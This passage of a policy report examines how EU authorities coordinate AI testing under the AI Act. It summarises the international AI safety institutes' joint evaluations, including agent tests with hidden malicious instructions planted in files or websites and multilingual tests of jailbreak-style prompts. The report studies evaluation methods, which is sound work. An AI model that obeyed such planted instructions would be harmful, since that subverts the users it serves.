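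Under the 2024 rules, the AI Office chairs the group, but the group can adopt non-binding recommendations to its members independently of the Board. In July 2025 the AI Office asked each Member State to nominate one technical-level representative and one substitute. The European Commission's letter, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025), announced a first meeting for early autumn. Countries that had not yet designated their authorities could provisionally nominate someone from a prospective authority, so the national delays need not have kept them out of the group.

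Each country's representative in the European group comes from its single point of contact. Ireland therefore has one seat for its 15 market surveillance authorities, the same as a country with only one authority. If the group recommends a way to test credit-scoring software, the Irish representative has to pass it on to the financial supervisor, which has no seat in the group. In a country with many authorities, common practice may depend as much on the national coordinator as on the European group.

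Only market surveillance authorities and the Commission may attend the group's meetings. This makes it easier for officials to discuss weaknesses in their own methods or in a named product, but it also means that companies, researchers and civil society cannot judge how much the group has done.

A separate sub-group does similar work for notifying authorities, which monitor notified bodies. National market surveillance authorities can also ask the scientific panel for support (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026).

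Joint investigations could do more to align evaluation methods, because authorities have to agree on a method before they can publish a single result. Under Article 74(11), national authorities can propose joint investigations, either among themselves or with the Commission, and the AI Office provides coordination support.

Example (the investigation is invented):

Authorities in Estonia, Portugal and Belgium investigate software that scores school exams. They first have to decide how many exam papers to use, whether to count all errors or only those that change a pass into a fail, and how to compare pupils with different first languages. When they finish, they have a written method that other authorities could use.

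Joint investigations cover only categories of high-risk AI that present a serious risk in two or more Member States, according to the text in DATUREX's *Recital 160*. Someone must already have found that risk, presumably with a national method, so joint investigations will tend to come after the first separate tests. Participation is optional, and the authorities can return to their own methods afterwards. There are no completed cases yet to show whether they do.

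### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last of these is for developers of models with systemic risk. It describes model evaluations in more detail than any Commission guideline describes the testing of high-risk systems. A company that signs it undertakes to:

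- examine four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people;
- choose methods that suit each risk, such as sets of questions, practical tasks, adversarial testing, or studies that compare what people achieve with and without the model;
- make a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities, so that it does not look safe merely because the testers used weak prompts;
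- give the evaluators enough access, computing power and time;
- involve independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none;
- report its methods and results to the AI Office.

The chapter sets no compulsory benchmark and no pass mark. Each company defines its own levels of risk and decides which to accept, giving reasons, so two developers can follow the code and still accept different levels of risk. The rules for high-risk systems leave the same gap, but under the code all the reports go to the AI Office, which can compare them and ask a company why its test is weaker than a competitor's. No national authority has such an overview of recruitment software.

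The Commission's first list of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in another way.

The Commission and the AI Board confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the code was adequate. They assessed whether it covers the Act's obligations and helps companies apply them properly. Developers may therefore rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. The assessment concerns the text of the code, so it provides no evidence that any signatory tests its models well.

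Signatories also need help interpreting the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published fifteen months after the code, covers only one of the safety chapter's ten commitments. Commitment 8 requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance, and to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist. If well-resourced AI companies need this much help with a detailed voluntary text, a small national authority will probably need at least as much with a general one.

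The AI Office and the companies also discuss the code in a Signatory Taskforce. In July 2026, the Office explained to the taskforce how information about a model's use after release can feed into risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

The AI Office may have limited ability to check what developers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including evaluation results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the letter and reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies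 have changed their risk assessments in response.

National authorities are not parties to any of this. The code can still reach them in a few ways:

- Their governments took part through the Board, which received briefings on the drafts and assessed the final text.
- The transparency chapter helps companies that build products on a model to obtain information about it. An authority that examines such a product may find this information in the company's files.
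- Testing companies that learn to evaluate models under the code may offer the same methods to national authorities.

The last of these is speculative. The four risks in the safety chapter also have little to do with whether software ranks job applicants fairly. For most national inspectors, the code is an example of how to write evaluation requirements, and they would have to adapt it considerably.

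### What the Omnibus made voluntary

Until July 2026 the Commission could have given some of these instruments more legal weight. The original Act let it give a code of practice general validity within the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure for applying an EU law uniformly. The Act also required the Commission to adopt, by implementing act, a template for post-market monitoring plans. In these plans, providers of high-risk systems set out how they will collect and analyse data on their products' performance after sale.

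The Omnibus removed both powers. According to recital 41, codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so they do not need formal approval and an adequacy assessment is now enough. The Commission will publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply. The legislators expect this to let companies fit their monitoring to their own organisation.

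For codes, the change probably makes little practical difference. Companies can rely on an adequate code as before, and national authorities do not supervise general-purpose models. Member States do lose some formal control, however, because the Commission normally has to put a draft implementing act under the AI Act to a vote in a committee of their representatives. They have a say in adequacy assessments through the Board, but the Board is an advisory body.

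The monitoring template matters more for national testing.

Example (the companies are invented):

A compulsory template might have required two makers of CV-ranking software to record their error rates for men and women every three months, so an official in any country would have found comparable figures in the same place. Under a voluntary template, one company may still record these rates while the other records only customer complaints. The official could criticise the second company's monitoring plan but would have to argue from the general wording of Article 72.

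The result depends on how many companies use the template. Many may, since it saves them the work of designing a plan, but a company has less reason to use it the more it has to hide.

The EU has not given up compulsory forms altogether. Certain organisations must assess how high-risk AI will affect fundamental rights before they use it. The AI Office has drafted a template for these assessments and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Uuk reports that the organisations will have to use the final version and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Authorities will therefore receive the assessments in one format, a modest step towards comparable evidence.

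### How far non-binding guidance binds

A national authority cannot disregard EU guidance merely because it is voluntary, since a court may later rely on that guidance in ruling against it. The Court of Justice has developed this point in the judgments below, none of which concerns AI.

National courts' duty to consider recommendations comes from *Grimaldi* (1989), in which a worker in Belgium sought compensation for a hand disease that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases. He relied on Commission recommendations that proposed a broader European approach. The Court held that these gave him no directly enforceable rights, so a judge who has considered a recommendation may still decide against it.

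In *BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka* (2021), a depositor sued Bulgaria's central bank for damages after a Bulgarian bank failed and its depositors could not get at their money for months. The European Banking Authority had sent the central bank a recommendation in which it found a breach of EU law. The Court of Justice held that the national court had to take the recommendation into consideration, and that the depositor could rely on it although it was addressed to the central bank. The Court also declared part of the recommendation invalid. Guidance can thus expose an authority to claims from people it has harmed, but the Court can declare guidance invalid if it is unlawful.

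In *Fédération bancaire française* (2021), French banks objected to the European Banking Authority's guidelines on how to design and supervise retail banking products. The French supervisor had announced that it would comply with them. The Court of Justice held that nobody could ask it to annul the guidelines directly, because they had no binding legal effects. The banks could, however, challenge the supervisor's announcement in a French court, which could ask the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid. The Court found that they were, because the Authority had stayed within the powers EU legislators had given it.

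An earlier judgment, *Expedia* (2012), limits the effect on national authorities. The French competition authority had acted against a minor agreement between companies that fell below a threshold in a Commission notice. The Court held that the notice did not bind the French authority. It did bind the Commission to some extent, because an institution that publishes how it will use its discretion needs a good reason to depart from that policy.

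If the courts treat guidelines under the AI Act similarly, their strength will depend on who applies them. The AI Office would need a good reason to depart from the Commission's own guidelines. A national authority would be freer to depart from them, but should expect a court to ask why it did. If an authority withdrew a company's software, the company could cite a guideline in its appeal, or argue that the guideline goes beyond the Act.

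Critics object that soft law can bind in practice without democratic control. The Commission writes a guideline without a vote in the European Parliament. Companies follow it because that is safer than relying on their own interpretation, authorities follow it to avoid disputes, and courts consider it. After a few years, it may work much like a rule. Parliament raised this concern in a 2007 resolution on soft law and opposed using such instruments in place of legislation.

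Even governments find it difficult to challenge non-binding EU measures directly in court. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), Belgium asked the EU courts to annul a recommendation on online gambling. Advocate General Michal Bobek advised the Court of Justice that the courts should hear such cases when a recommendation leads national authorities to change what they do. The Court disagreed and dismissed the case as inadmissible.

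The later judgments partly answer the objection by confirming that national courts can refer guidance to the Court of Justice. But someone must first have a dispute and the money to pursue it, and a company that loses sales is more likely to have both than a job applicant rejected by an unfair system. The Parliament's access to the AI Board is also limited. In March 2025 the secretariats of two parliamentary committees asked to become observers, and the Board decided to analyse the request further.

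The objection has little force for testing so far, because the guidance contains few test methods to follow. It would become stronger if the Commission recommended a specific measure of fairness. The choice of measure can decide who passes, as it did for the two invented authorities that tested the same 500 men and 500 women.

### The Coordinated Plan on AI

The EU tried voluntary coordination on AI before it had an AI law. In December 2018 the Commission and the Member States agreed on a Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, which they revised in 2021. It encouraged every country to adopt a national AI strategy and invest more, but countries that did less faced no penalty. The plan concerned investment, research and skills far more than supervision, so it offers only indirect evidence of how voluntary coordination would work for safety testing.

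The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending, audited the plan in a 2024 report, *EU Artificial intelligence ambition*. It found the Commission's plans broadly comprehensive, but concluded that the Commission's coordination with the Member States had limited effects because it lacked the necessary governance tools and information.

The 2018 plan, for example, aimed for €20 billion of public and private investment by the end of 2020 and €20 billion a year over the following decade. The auditors criticised this target as vague and outdated, and found it unclear how much each Member State would contribute. A government could therefore support the target without committing to anything. The Commission also had no proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed. It had increased its own spending on AI research but had not significantly raised private co-financing.

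The plan's one testing measure was a set of sites, jointly funded by the EU and Member States from 2023, where companies can try out AI for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities. The sites have no enforcement role, but authorities could use their equipment and staff.

Information about national progress came late. In 2024, six years after the first plan, the OECD surveyed and interviewed the Member States and prepared a note on each. For example, the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes Denmark's approach, which had three guiding principles and four initiatives, including a digital taskforce for AI. Such notes show what each government has started but are less useful for finding out whether countries' approaches have become more alike.

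Most of the plan's role has passed to two newer programmes, the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 and the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which rely more on EU funding and infrastructure. After one year, the Commission counted 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers, and 13 smaller "antennas" linked to them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026). The Commission had also opened a service desk to help organisations apply the AI Act.

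Coordination of national strategies continues in the AI Board, where in March 2026 the Commission outlined its next steps for aligning them. The auditors' criticism is also relevant there. The Board hears presentations from countries that offer them, but the Commission can tell whether a method has spread only if every authority reports which methods it uses. Authorities could include this in their annual reports to the Commission without a new law.

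## What has joint testing by public AI institutes shown?

Besides telling one another which methods they use, public AI institutes have run the same tests on the same models, compared the results and looked for the causes of any differences. A difference may come from the instructions given to the model, the translation, the software tools, the scoring or the choice of test cases. Once the institutes know the cause, they can correct a mistake, agree on a common setting or report the difference openly. Nobody has to adopt the outcome, but the participants have practised using a shared method.

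The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, has published three joint testing exercises. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union (represented by the AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The exercises tested general-purpose models and agents built on them, not high-risk products such as recruitment software, and the organisers cared more about methods than about the models' scores. They are still the most direct evidence of how much evaluators' choices affect test results.

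### November 2024: one model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the scores they obtained on two public benchmarks, one of school mathematics problems and one of reading comprehension questions, some of which have no answer.

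| | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (correct answers) | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, Singapore's first result was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. The three institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the model reaches the length limit or the software extracts the wrong number. After the institutes corrected these problems, all three scores were within 1.6 points of each other.

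The reading comprehension scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently. The American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. By sharing code, the teams could explain the gap but not determine which score was right, because that depends on whether the test is meant to measure the model's best or ordinary performance.

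Example (the limit is invented):

If a rule required a reading comprehension score of at least 80, the model would pass in the United States and fail in Singapore and the United Kingdom, although all three institutes tested the same model on the same benchmark.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes concluded from this that institutes should clarify their methods before testing, for instance by registering the experiment in advance, and agree on how to report negative results. They can also publish the range of scores that different instructions produce instead of a single figure. The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

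### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). One strand dealt with cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, which tested whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages.

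Singapore ran the tests on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The full set had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. Another model rated whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked the ratings.

Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The judge was less reliable in some languages than in others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that the judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages.

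Some human reviewers also changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers. The published results come from a single run per language, although the Singapore team considered three trial runs in English and two in Japanese consistent enough. Japan and Australia also repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computer set-ups.

Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, trying several judge models and instructions, writing clearer rules for borderline answers, and repeating the runs. These recommendations would all apply to a common European test. But the exercise covered only two of the EU's 24 official languages, English and French, so it did not show whether a safeguard that works in French also works in Greek or Polish.

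### July 2025: AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as an email program or a web browser. The July 2025 exercise on agents is the Network's largest so far, with about 70 named contributors. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on its two strands in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that nothing could go wrong in the real world. The tasks covered three situations:

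- The user asks for something harmful. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or website contains a hidden malicious instruction. The agent passes if that instruction has no effect, but fails if it refuses the harmless task.
- The request is harmless but unclear or risky, for example because two contacts have the same name. The agent passes if it asks which one the user means, or otherwise finishes the task safely.

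The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Each figure comes from a single run. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could explain many of the differences between languages.

Scoring caused more difficulty than in the earlier exercise. Two judge models disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some disagreements were about the task itself. In one case, the reviewers recognised a request to move money out of stolen accounts as malicious, but the judge models did not. Others were about the agent's behaviour. If an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the reviewers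 marked it as a failure, but some judge models marked it as a pass.

Human reviewers also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. When a case was hard to judge, some chose a verdict anyway and others marked it "not applicable". Someone has to decide in advance what counts as safe, because more test cases would not settle such questions. Seah and colleagues recommend doing this for each ambiguous task.

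An agent can also pass a safety test because it is incompetent rather than safe. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often started harmful tasks but could not finish them because they struggled with the translated tools. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improve. The French team considered an overall pass rate extremely difficult to interpret and recommended a separate rate for each situation.

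Teams using a shared spreadsheet still reported different figures. In the appendices, the French team puts the larger model's overall pass rate in English at 60%, while the Canadian team puts it at 57.1%. The teams may have handled unscorable tasks differently. The gap is small, but it would matter if the pass mark were 60%.

#### The cybersecurity strand

The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The others were Australia and the United Kingdom, which led the strand. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

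Two open models, labelled E and F, had to find hidden strings of text in practice systems. The tests used 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. All three institutes started from the same settings, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). They then divided the work and changed one setting at a time.

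| What changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The largest effect: in one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench |
| Temperature (randomness of the model's output) | Model E did worse at high settings; Model F hardly changed |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost none |
| Wording of the instructions | Not significant |
| Removing one tool | Not significant; the models usually found a substitute |

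The model reported as sensitive to temperature is Model E in the results sections but Model F in the closing list of findings. The two models had different default limits on how varied their output could be, which may explain why only one of them reacted. Testers who agree on a temperature may therefore still run different tests if they have not compared the other settings.

Results also depended on how many times a model attempted each task. On Intercode, Model E solved 49% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did so for 57%. If a model solves a task half the time and two authorities each test it once, they will get different results half the time. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so increasing the number to ten added little.

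Some failures were the testers' fault. One task named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the test machine could not download a file, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The scores alone therefore understated what the models could do, which in a test of dangerous abilities makes a model look safer than it is.

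Seah and colleagues suggest trying out settings on a few tasks before the full test, keeping the token limit above the point where more tokens stop helping, and checking that every task is solvable. They tested only two models, and stronger ones may respond differently. The strand was designed to measure the effect of each setting, not how closely the three institutes' results agreed.

### The Network since the joint exercises

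In December 2025, members confirmed a new name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The group is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom coordinates it in 2026.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that the Network had published no fourth exercise by October 2026. Two members, South Korea and Singapore, continued on their own, with no EU institute taking part. They tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office and customer service tasks (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). They wanted to follow up a problem from the July 2025 exercise, in which agents had mishandled data with no attacker involved (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026).

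The Network has also begun to write guidance based on its experience. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which members agree, including the need for clear objectives, repeatable methods, estimates of uncertainty and attention to different languages. Members had not agreed on how to test complete AI systems, as opposed to models. National authorities will have to test complete systems under the AI Act.

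In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside evaluators. It recommends that they always score outputs in the same way, but allows them to adapt the instructions to each model to find out the most it can do. This would help with the reading comprehension gap of 2024, because each institute would at least have to say whether it was measuring how models perform with the same instructions or the most each model can do.

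The document does not cover agents, adversarial testing or how to interpret results. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Interpretation is the larger gap for a regulator, who has to decide whether a score is good enough.

If this guidance makes testing more similar across Europe, the influence will have come partly from outside the EU. The American institute says that the members' preliminary consensus reflects much of its own work, and that it will continue to advocate for US interests in the Network (NIST, 2026).

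### Participation is not convergence

France is the only Member State with its own seat in the Network. The AI Office represents the EU as a whole, but officials in the other Member States get no practice in running tests from its participation. According to LawAI, Germany is setting up its new institute partly to meet a commitment from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to support such institutes and links between them.

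Members also take part to different degrees. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* compares who designed and who ran the tests in each exercise. France contributed new tasks and its own variations on the July 2025 exercise. The AI Office ran tests and analysed transcripts, but the published reports, which may omit some contributions, do not record it designing any part. Running someone else's test is useful training for an enforcer, but it does not show that the AI Office could design one for a risk the other members had not covered.

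The exercises also do not show that the institutes' methods are becoming more alike. The models, tasks and languages changed each time, so the results of one exercise cannot serve as a baseline for the next. The corrected mathematics scores of 2024 come closest to showing measured convergence, but they cover only one benchmark and three institutes, none of which belongs to an EU country.

A market surveillance authority is not bound by anything the institutes agree on, but it could adopt some of their practices, such as keeping full logs, repeating each test and checking that the scoring software reads the answers correctly. An official testing an AI agent that screens job applications will face the same problems as the institutes did, though the joint exercises will not help that official choose a fairness measure.

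### Three political agreements in 2026

European governments made several promises about joint evaluation in 2026. The three agreements below all concern the most advanced ("frontier") models, which the AI Office supervises. None of them changes what a market surveillance authority must do.

The Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) agreed that INESIA and its German counterpart would share best practices, knowledge and expertise. The Council's conclusions mention neither a common test nor a duty to accept each other's results. In a separate declaration on 17 July, the two governments said that they also want to strengthen the AI Office's expertise and raise the subject in the EU, NATO and the United Nations, according to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026). MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026)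 reports that some projects are already under way, but Alliancy notes that the declaration gives no details of projects or funding. Germany and the United Kingdom have also promised to share best practice on evaluation, according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce.

On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and for assessment by qualified outside experts with sufficient access. They also want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new international body. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, names Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain among the signatories. France did not sign, and neither did the United States, China or the United Kingdom. The call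 does not create any rules, and governments would still have to agree on the standards and on the level of capability at which the proposed body would step in.

In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* of 9 November, published by the Élysée (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to build on existing ones and include common technical standards, tools and methods. This is closer to a shared test than the Franco-German exchange of best practices, but the parties still have to write the framework and decide how it relates to the EU's code of practice, which already describes model evaluations for developers.

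In her State of the Union address in September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen committed the EU to working with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners to evaluate and verify advanced models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*.

### Shared testing capacity in the EU

Keeping these promises will require staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, just before the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect. The July 2025 exercise had about twice as many named contributors, although they did not work on it full-time. Even if the Commission appoints outside experts for an evaluation, the unit still has to specify the work and judge the results.

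National authorities have two other places to turn to for help with testing.

The scientific panel has started work. It can advise national authorities, and under Article 68 it also helps develop methods for evaluating general-purpose models. Article 69 allows the EU to charge Member States for the panel's advice. A fee could discourage the authorities with the smallest budgets, which probably need the help most.

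The testing support structures under Article 84 could more easily spread a common method. They are to develop new analysis techniques as well as test products for authorities. If authorities in five countries sent their recruitment software to the same structure, they would probably get results based on the same measures and data, even if they had never discussed a method with each other. Each authority would still decide whether the software passes.

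Article 84 sets no deadline for the Commission to designate the first structure. An authority that wants to rely on one in December 2027 would need it running well before then, because testers find many faults only after the first run, as the July 2025 exercise showed.

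## When do national regulators follow guidance they may ignore?

Nobody can yet observe whether national authorities will adopt the methods that testing support structures or networks of institutes recommend. All the studies in this section therefore come from fields other than AI, and examine how national regulators treat non-binding EU guidance in finance, competition, environmental and social policy.

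The studies also measure different things. Some record whether a country has written the guidance into its own rules, and others count how often officials cite it. Only a few show how officials treated a particular company, which is the closest equivalent to an authority testing a product.

### Twenty-nine securities regulators

Before 2011, the national authorities that supervise trading in shares and bonds worked together in the Committee of European Securities Regulators. Its members came from the 27 countries then in the EU, Norway and Iceland, and its standards did not bind them. Maggetti and Gilardi (2011), in *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks and the domestic adoption*, examined whether the 29 countries adopted four of its texts:

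- a 2002 standard on protecting investors;
- two standards, from 2003 and 2004–2005, on enforcing international accounting rules;
- guidelines from 2006 on letting investment funds operate across borders.

The committee's review panel gave each item in a text a score of 1 if the country had put it into a compulsory national regulation, 0.5 if it had done so in part, and 0 if not at all. Maggetti and Gilardi averaged these scores and sorted the countries into groups. Some had adopted all four texts in full, some had picked a few, and others had adopted most of them in part. Austria and Iceland had adopted only the fund guidelines, which were less demanding.

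The usual explanations for how well countries apply binding EU law did not fit this pattern. Italy and Portugal adopted the standards in full, although many political actors there can block a change. The United Kingdom and Ireland, whose rules were already close to the standards, adopted them in full, but so did Greece and Cyprus, whose rules were among the least compatible.

Maggetti and Gilardi then counted the years that each pair of regulators had sat together on the committee, its board and its working groups. A regulator with many such ties is "central" in the network. They had data over time for only one text, the 2003 accounting standard, so the figures below concern that standard alone. The standard error shows how uncertain each estimate is.

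| Outcome | Factor | Estimate (standard error) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by 2006 | Centrality | 0.41 (0.18) | Central regulators had adopted more |
| Adoption by 2006 | Number of national bodies involved in enforcement | 0.14 (0.11) | No clear effect |
| Rise in adoption, 2006 to 2010 | Adoption in 2006 | −0.65 (0.12) | Late adopters caught up |
| Centrality | Number of employees | 8.11 (6.42) | No clear effect |

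The 95% interval for centrality runs from about 0.06 to 0.76, so the direction of the association is clearer than its size. Centrality may not be the cause, because regulators from older Member States were much more central and the calculation does not separate centrality from length of membership. Keen regulators might also both join more working groups and adopt standards sooner.

The catching up is easier to interpret.

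Example (the starting scores are invented):

If one country scored 0.2 in 2006 and another scored 0.8, the estimates predict scores of about 0.77 and 0.98 in 2010, so the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.21.

This is partly due to the scale, because a country already near 1 has little room to rise. Even so, most countries had adopted the standard by 2010 without being legally required to. Maggetti and Gilardi think their results are probably an upper limit for such networks, because they chose a well-organised network and its most consistently adopted standard.

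The result for the number of national bodies is mildly reassuring for a country such as Ireland, which has 15 market surveillance authorities for AI. But the score covers only the content of the national rules, so two regulators with a score of 1 could have checked company accounts in quite different ways.

Later studies covered other networks. *The Politics of Network Governance in Europe* reports considerable adoption among energy regulators, and perhaps a small positive effect of centrality in the network. Gilardi and Maggetti (2014) compared the four main European networks of regulators and found that monitoring and public reporting raised the final level of adoption. Countries also adopted guidance earlier in fields where their decisions strongly affect one another.

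### What officials cite

The European Network of Soft Law Research (SoLaR) tried to study daily practice more closely. Its researchers sent questionnaires to courts and authorities, interviewed officials and searched published decisions. Láncos (2022), who contributed the research on Hungary, reports in *The Many Facets of EU Soft Law* that the project led to a 2021 book with ten chapters on the use of EU soft law in the Member States. The samples differ from chapter to chapter, so the book can't be used to rank the countries.

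In their chapter *EU soft law in Cyprus*, Xanthoulis and Karatzia examined 496 decisions that the national competition authority made from 2009 to 2019 and found 108 references to EU soft law. More than half were to a single Commission notice on how to define the market in which companies compete. The authority told the researchers that its investigators decide case by case whether they need such a document.

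The Cypriot securities regulator informs companies about EU guidelines through circulars. Of the 544 circulars that Xanthoulis and Karatzia collected, 70 mention EU soft law. In some, the regulator tells companies to "make every effort" to comply. In others, it says that it expects full compliance, or only encourages it. The Cypriot competition authority, by contrast, has never put EU guidance into a national document.

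A citation is also weak evidence that guidance changed a decision. Hungarian judges told Láncos that they generally use EU soft law to reinforce an argument. If they disagree with it, they leave it out or point out that it does not bind them. An official could likewise choose a fairness measure first and then look for a guideline to support it.

In *Verba Volant, Quoque (Soft Law) Scripta?*, Gentile wanted to compare how French and British authorities had implemented the same EU documents on competition and the environment, but the two countries had not implemented the same ones. Her sample of eight national measures is not systematic, but it shows that two countries can both use EU guidance with little overlap in the documents they implement.

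### Nine instruments in Germany

Other researchers start from the EU document and ask what became of it. Hartlapp, in *Soft law implementation in the EU multilevel system*, traced nine non-binding instruments in Germany through documents and 15 interviews with officials and judges. She distinguishes between three outcomes:

- no effect, because officials do not know the instrument or reject it;
- soft use, for example in a national guideline or in administrative routine;
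- hardening, when a national law or a court ruling takes over the content.

She counts eight of the nine instruments as having had an effect. That count is generous, because it includes an EU guide on social criteria in public purchasing that appeared after the equivalent German guide. The German government had also decided to legislate on equal pay before the Commission issued its recommendation on pay transparency, but the recommendation still shaped the law's content, because the drafters took the definition of "work of equal value" directly from it.

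The environmental cases give the closest view of actual practice. German officials often refer to EU guidance on protecting natural habitats when assessing a project's impact, and a working group of federal and state ministries translated the EU guidance on water. Practice still varies considerably between the German states, even though they share a language and a federal government, so guidance will probably leave larger differences between 27 countries.

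### Comply or explain in finance

Four of Hartlapp's nine instruments came from the European Securities and Markets Authority, which replaced the old committee of regulators. It is one of three European Supervisory Authorities, alongside those for banking and insurance. All three use the comply-or-explain procedure, so a national supervisor that does not follow a guideline has to give its reasons.

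All four securities guidelines took effect in Germany. The national supervisor put three of them into circulars or information sheets, and the government changed existing legislation to reflect two. Officials compared having to explain a refusal to "being in the pillory". They usually adopted the text unchanged.

Hubkova (2022), in *EU acts without binding legal force producing binding legal effects*, mentions refusals recorded for Austria, Germany and Finland, each concerning a different banking guideline from 2015. She explains that a supervisor usually refuses because national law does not allow it to adopt the guideline. In some countries several authorities share the work, so one may report that it will not comply because another is responsible.

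This makes the published compliance tables hard to interpret. A supervisor may refuse for reasons unrelated to the guideline's merits, and a promise to comply does not show how the supervisor later treats a bank. Some guidelines therefore include requests for further reporting. Under its guidelines on the submission of information, for instance, the insurance authority asks national supervisors for a progress report every February. Neither Hartlapp nor Hubkova calculates a compliance rate, so their evidence is more useful for explaining how the pressure works than for estimating how often it succeeds.

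### How the Czech central bank makes guidelines compulsory

A European guideline leaves the national supervisor a choice. Hubkova shows how the Czech National Bank, which supervises the country's financial companies, removes that choice for the companies:

1. A 2013 EU directive on banking supervision asks the European Banking Authority to write guidelines on how supervisors should review credit institutions.
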